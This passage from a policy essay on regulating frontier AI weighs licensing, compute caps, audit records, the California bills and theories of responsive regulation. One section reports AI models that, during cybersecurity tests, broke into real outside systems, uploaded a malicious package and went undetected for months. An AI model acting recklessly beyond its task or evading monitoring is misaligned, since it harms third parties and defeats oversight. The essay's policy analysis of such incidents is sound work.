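Anderljung and colleagues suggest that licences for release might need to go with licences for development. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally and test them on outside workers long before they sell them. A regulator who first sees a model when it reaches the market has missed these stages. An evaluator inside the company would see them too, however, so the case for requiring permission is strongest where events move faster than a person can read the logs.

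Whether missing proof of safety justifies a limit on the activity also depends on how the harm compares with the benefits of going ahead. Suppose a legislator believes that a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as a harmless one would do good. By the formula for the burden of proof, release is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. This legislator could consistently support compulsory audits and allow the release of a model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A limit must also reduce the total danger, which it might not do if the work moved to a country with weaker rules.

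A legislator who accepts the premises must therefore accept some power to stop a dangerous model, and a standard for using it. The legislator can still put the burden of proof on either the developer or the government, and can accept or reject a cap. Those choices depend on estimates of harm, benefit and warning time, on which supporters of audit can reasonably disagree.

### The records each limit needs

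The practical claim is much more convincing. Officials cannot enforce a limit on something that nobody records, and most hard limits depend on information that the milder rules already require or could require.

| Hard limit | What officials need to know | Milder rule that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | How much compute the company uses for each purpose | SB 27's monthly reports |
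| Waiting period before internal use | When the weights last changed, and who has used the model since | SB 53's summaries of internal risk, in small part |
| Licence to release a model | Test results the developer did not select | AB 1's embedded evaluators |
| Risk bound | How often small failures and near misses happen, and in how many uses | Incident reports, if they cover near misses |
| National cap on training compute | The total compute behind each model | EU notification above 10²⁵ FLOP |
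| Worldwide cap on training compute | Where the chips are and who controls them | None; it needs sales records and inspections of data centres |

A cap on reported compute is only as strict as the report. If a company's true figure could be 6 percent higher than the one auditors see, a regulator who wants research to stay below 40 percent of all compute has to reject any reported share above

40 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 37.7 percent

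With a 30 percent error, the regulator would have to reject anything above 30.8 percent, so honest companies would lose almost a quarter of their allowance because of dishonest ones. Better audits therefore let a government set a looser cap for the same protection.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes connecting the records directly to the limits. It adapts the system financial regulators built after the 2008 crisis, which requires banks to hold extra capital as risks build up across the whole financial system. In the proposal's first layer, people who find a problem in an AI system report it to a coordinator, who alerts those able to defend against it. The second layer adjusts the safety buffers developers must keep. The approach suits risks that build up inside several companies' laboratories at once, because no single company's report would reveal the pattern.

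Hard limits need records, but incident reports are useful to other companies and the police even if no limit ever follows. Registration and audit barely begin to build the inspection system that a worldwide compute cap needs, so they are a much better foundation for licences and research caps than for a treaty like MIRI's.

### California from veto to proposed cap

California is the best test of the political claim. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He added that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He accepted that California might have to act alone, provided its rules rested on evidence.

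Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, exactly a year after the veto. In September 2026 he signed the laws on voluntary audits and auditor registration, and on 18 September he issued the executive order. It gave his agencies until 16 November to advise him on stationing evaluators in laboratories, outside verification of companies' filings, a regularly tested "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the kill switch came from the bill he had vetoed. He was also considering a special session of the legislature.

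None of the four subjects in the order mentioned a cap, but the agencies' report recommended that the state be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also proposed independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the four outside advisers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

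AB 1 and SB 27 followed on 7 December, along with SB 11, the proposed moratorium. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the November recommendations and in some places go further. He thinks a bill like SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier.

These bills came 26 months after the veto, but SB 53 was probably not the main cause. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm over AI agents that broke out of tests, and over a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. The stricter bill, SB 1047, also came first. SB 53 was a retreat from it, and the legislature has since returned to some of the earlier ideas. SB 53 contributed a text to amend and a set of company filings to verify, so legislators did not have to start again.

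Elsewhere, mild rules have not led to hard limits, and some provisions have been dropped. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York removed the prohibition from its RAISE Act and kept the disclosure duties. Even California has not yet passed a hard limit.

### What the break-ins show about audit

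The incidents that changed the debate mostly happened during tests. In addition to the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had a simulated task, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during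 testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These cases are strong evidence against relying on an audit just before release, because the harm came earlier. They also cast doubt on companies' own monitoring. According to Newsom's executive order, some agents hacked other companies "undetected for months". An outside evaluator might have noticed sooner, but might also have missed the hacking if they relied on the same incomplete logs.

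More auditing could cause more incidents of this kind, since auditors have to run dangerous tests too. An evaluator who connected a test machine to the internet by mistake would create the same hazard as a developer who did so. Any law that requires more testing should therefore set rules for how evaluators contain the models they test.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for a risk bound or a compute cap. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many similar tests the companies ran. The incidents also don't show that compulsory audits fail, because no American law required one. The most direct remedy would have been a rule that machines used for dangerous tests have no route to the internet, with an inspector to check. Such a rule is stricter than disclosure, but it doesn't require proof that the model is safe or a limit on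 its size.

One response in Congress was the AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors unveiled in July after the OpenAI hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order could have ended the attacks only after somebody noticed them, which took months.

### Answering conduct or capability

A legislature that expects to tighten its rules has to decide what should trigger the change. The best-known theory comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. At the base, officials persuade companies to comply. If a company resists, they move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. If it starts to cooperate, they move back down. Most cases are resolved by persuasion because companies know they could eventually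 lose their licence.

On this theory, mild rules work only if officials can also impose a severe sanction, even if they rarely do. This is a better reason than the five-step argument for adding a halting power to an audit law. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a weak top sanction for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The pyramid also assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other for a long time. Suppose a company gains g by breaking a rule this quarter, then loses ℓ in every later quarter because officials have become stricter. If it values each quarter at a fraction δ of the one before, obeying the rule pays as long as

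g < ℓ × δ / (1 − δ)

Breaking the rule might gain a company $1 billion now and lose it $200 million a quarter afterwards. A company with a quarterly discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would obey, because it values those future losses at $3.8 billion. But if a company sees an even chance each quarter that the race to superintelligence will end, its δ is about 0.5. It values the same losses at only about $200 million, so it breaks the rule.

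A deeper problem is that a company that follows the rules can still build a dangerous model. Suppose one developer files every report on time but has a model that could help experts design a pathogen, while another hides minor faults in a weak chatbot. Under the pyramid, officials would focus on the second company, although the first company's model is more dangerous.

If-then rules depend on AI capabilities instead. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Strict requirements would begin at once if progress were fast and relax if it slowed. Until such laws exist, they wrote, companies should commit to specific safety measures they will take if they find specific dangerous capabilities. They also wrote that governments should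 be ready to license development or halt it in response to worrying capabilities.

An automatic rule avoids months of legislative debate after the danger appears. It fails if tests miss the capability, or if the company that runs them has a reason not to find it. Independent audits partly address this problem, since the evaluator loses nothing when a trigger is met. The two theories also work well together. A model's capability can determine the minimum safeguards for every developer of that kind of model, and a company's conduct can determine how often it is inspected and how much it is fined. Good behaviour should never exempt a company from the capability rule.

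Rules can also become more precise without becoming stricter. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies this idea to nine safety practices, including model evaluation and the protection of weights. It recommends that governments start with broad principles under close supervision, build expertise and then probably replace many of them with specific rules. A duty to "contain models during dangerous tests" could become a list of permitted network connections once officials know which ones are safe. Experience with audits would then improve the wording of a limit without necessarily lowering the permitted risk.

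### Evidence for easing a limit

If regulators can tighten a limit when evidence shows more risk, they should also be able to loosen it when evidence shows less. A large trial might show that a model gives novices no meaningful help with a pathogen. Software makers might fix the weaknesses that made a model's hacking skills dangerous. A safety method might keep working on new models as its inventors predicted, including in tests designed to break it. Each of these developments should loosen only the limit it bears on.

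A quiet year is poor evidence unless someone was watching closely. Suppose five serious incidents are expected in a year, they happen independently, and the reporting system catches each with probability d. The chance that officials hear of none is

e^(−5d)

If the danger has not changed and the system catches 20 percent of incidents, there is a 37 percent chance that it detects none in a year. If it catches 90 percent, that chance falls to about 1 percent, so a year with no detected incidents is strong evidence that incidents have become rarer. Companies that want looser limits therefore have an interest in thorough audits.

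Bank regulation already has a limit that can be tightened and loosened. Under the international Basel III standards, regulators can make banks hold more capital during a lending boom and lift the requirement in a crisis. The Bank of England cut this extra requirement from 1 percent to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic began. Banks usually get up to a year's notice of an increase, while cuts take effect immediately. AI limits should instead tighten immediately and loosen after a delay, because a sudden jump in capability calls for a fast response, while there is time to repeat a test with a reassuring result.

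### Too slow, or too hard to undo

Some supporters of hard limits think there is no time to regulate step by step. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, told his followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, although this is very uncertain (Newsweek). If AB 1 and SB 27 pass by a simple majority in 2027, they will normally take effect in January 2028, more than three years after the veto of SB 1047. A legislature that waited for the results of each rule before writing the next could easily take a decade to reach hard limits.

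Skipping the milder rules saves less time than it seems to, because a licensing office still has to hire evaluators and gather records before it can judge an application. A legislature can build that capacity and pass the limits at the same time, as SB 27 is meant to do with its monthly reports and research cap. People who think very little time is left have the most reason to favour simple limits that need few records, such as a compute cap, rather than wait for a numerical risk bound.

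The opposite complaint is that governments rarely give powers back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in which the American government grew in each crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never to its earlier size. A temporary cap could persist in the same way, because the agency that enforces it will have staff and a budget to defend, and nobody can prove that a catastrophe would have happened without it. Bommasani and colleagues make a milder version of this point, warning that early design choices shape policy for years.

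The evidence from AI regulation so far gives the ratchet theory mixed support. Biden's reporting rule disappeared within 15 months, and New York weakened its bill before it took effect. But in two months, California's agencies turned a request for advice on four subjects into a proposal that included a cap. Expiry dates are a sensible precaution because supporters of a limit have to win the argument again to keep it. However, a limit could lapse during a political deadlock while the danger was growing.

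Dean Ball would avoid much of this regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that governments cannot expect absolute control over AI development, because AI skills spread quickly to small groups whose work officials can hardly follow. He thinks governments should aim for "a modicum of order" instead. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Standards could change without new legislation, and a developer that found one certifier unreasonable could go to another.

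That freedom is also the plan's main weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Government oversight of the certifiers might prevent a repeat, but it would need much of the expertise that Ball hopes to leave to the private sector. Protection from lawsuits would also reduce the deterrent effect of liability, which is already too small for the largest harms.

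Advocates of private governance, like many economists, also worry that established companies will turn regulation to their own advantage. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but a fifth of the research budget of a laboratory that spends $100 million on research. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, and would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off than their smaller rivals. His reply is convincing for SB 27, which starts at $1 billion of research spending, but less so for AB 1, whose heavier duties start at $100 million.

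Large companies can also gain influence by helping to write the standards, since they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed countering regulatory capture by giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations, so that a private deal between officials and industry would be hard to hide. California falls far short of this, since SB 53's anonymised yearly incident report gives outside groups too little information to challenge a decision about a particular company.
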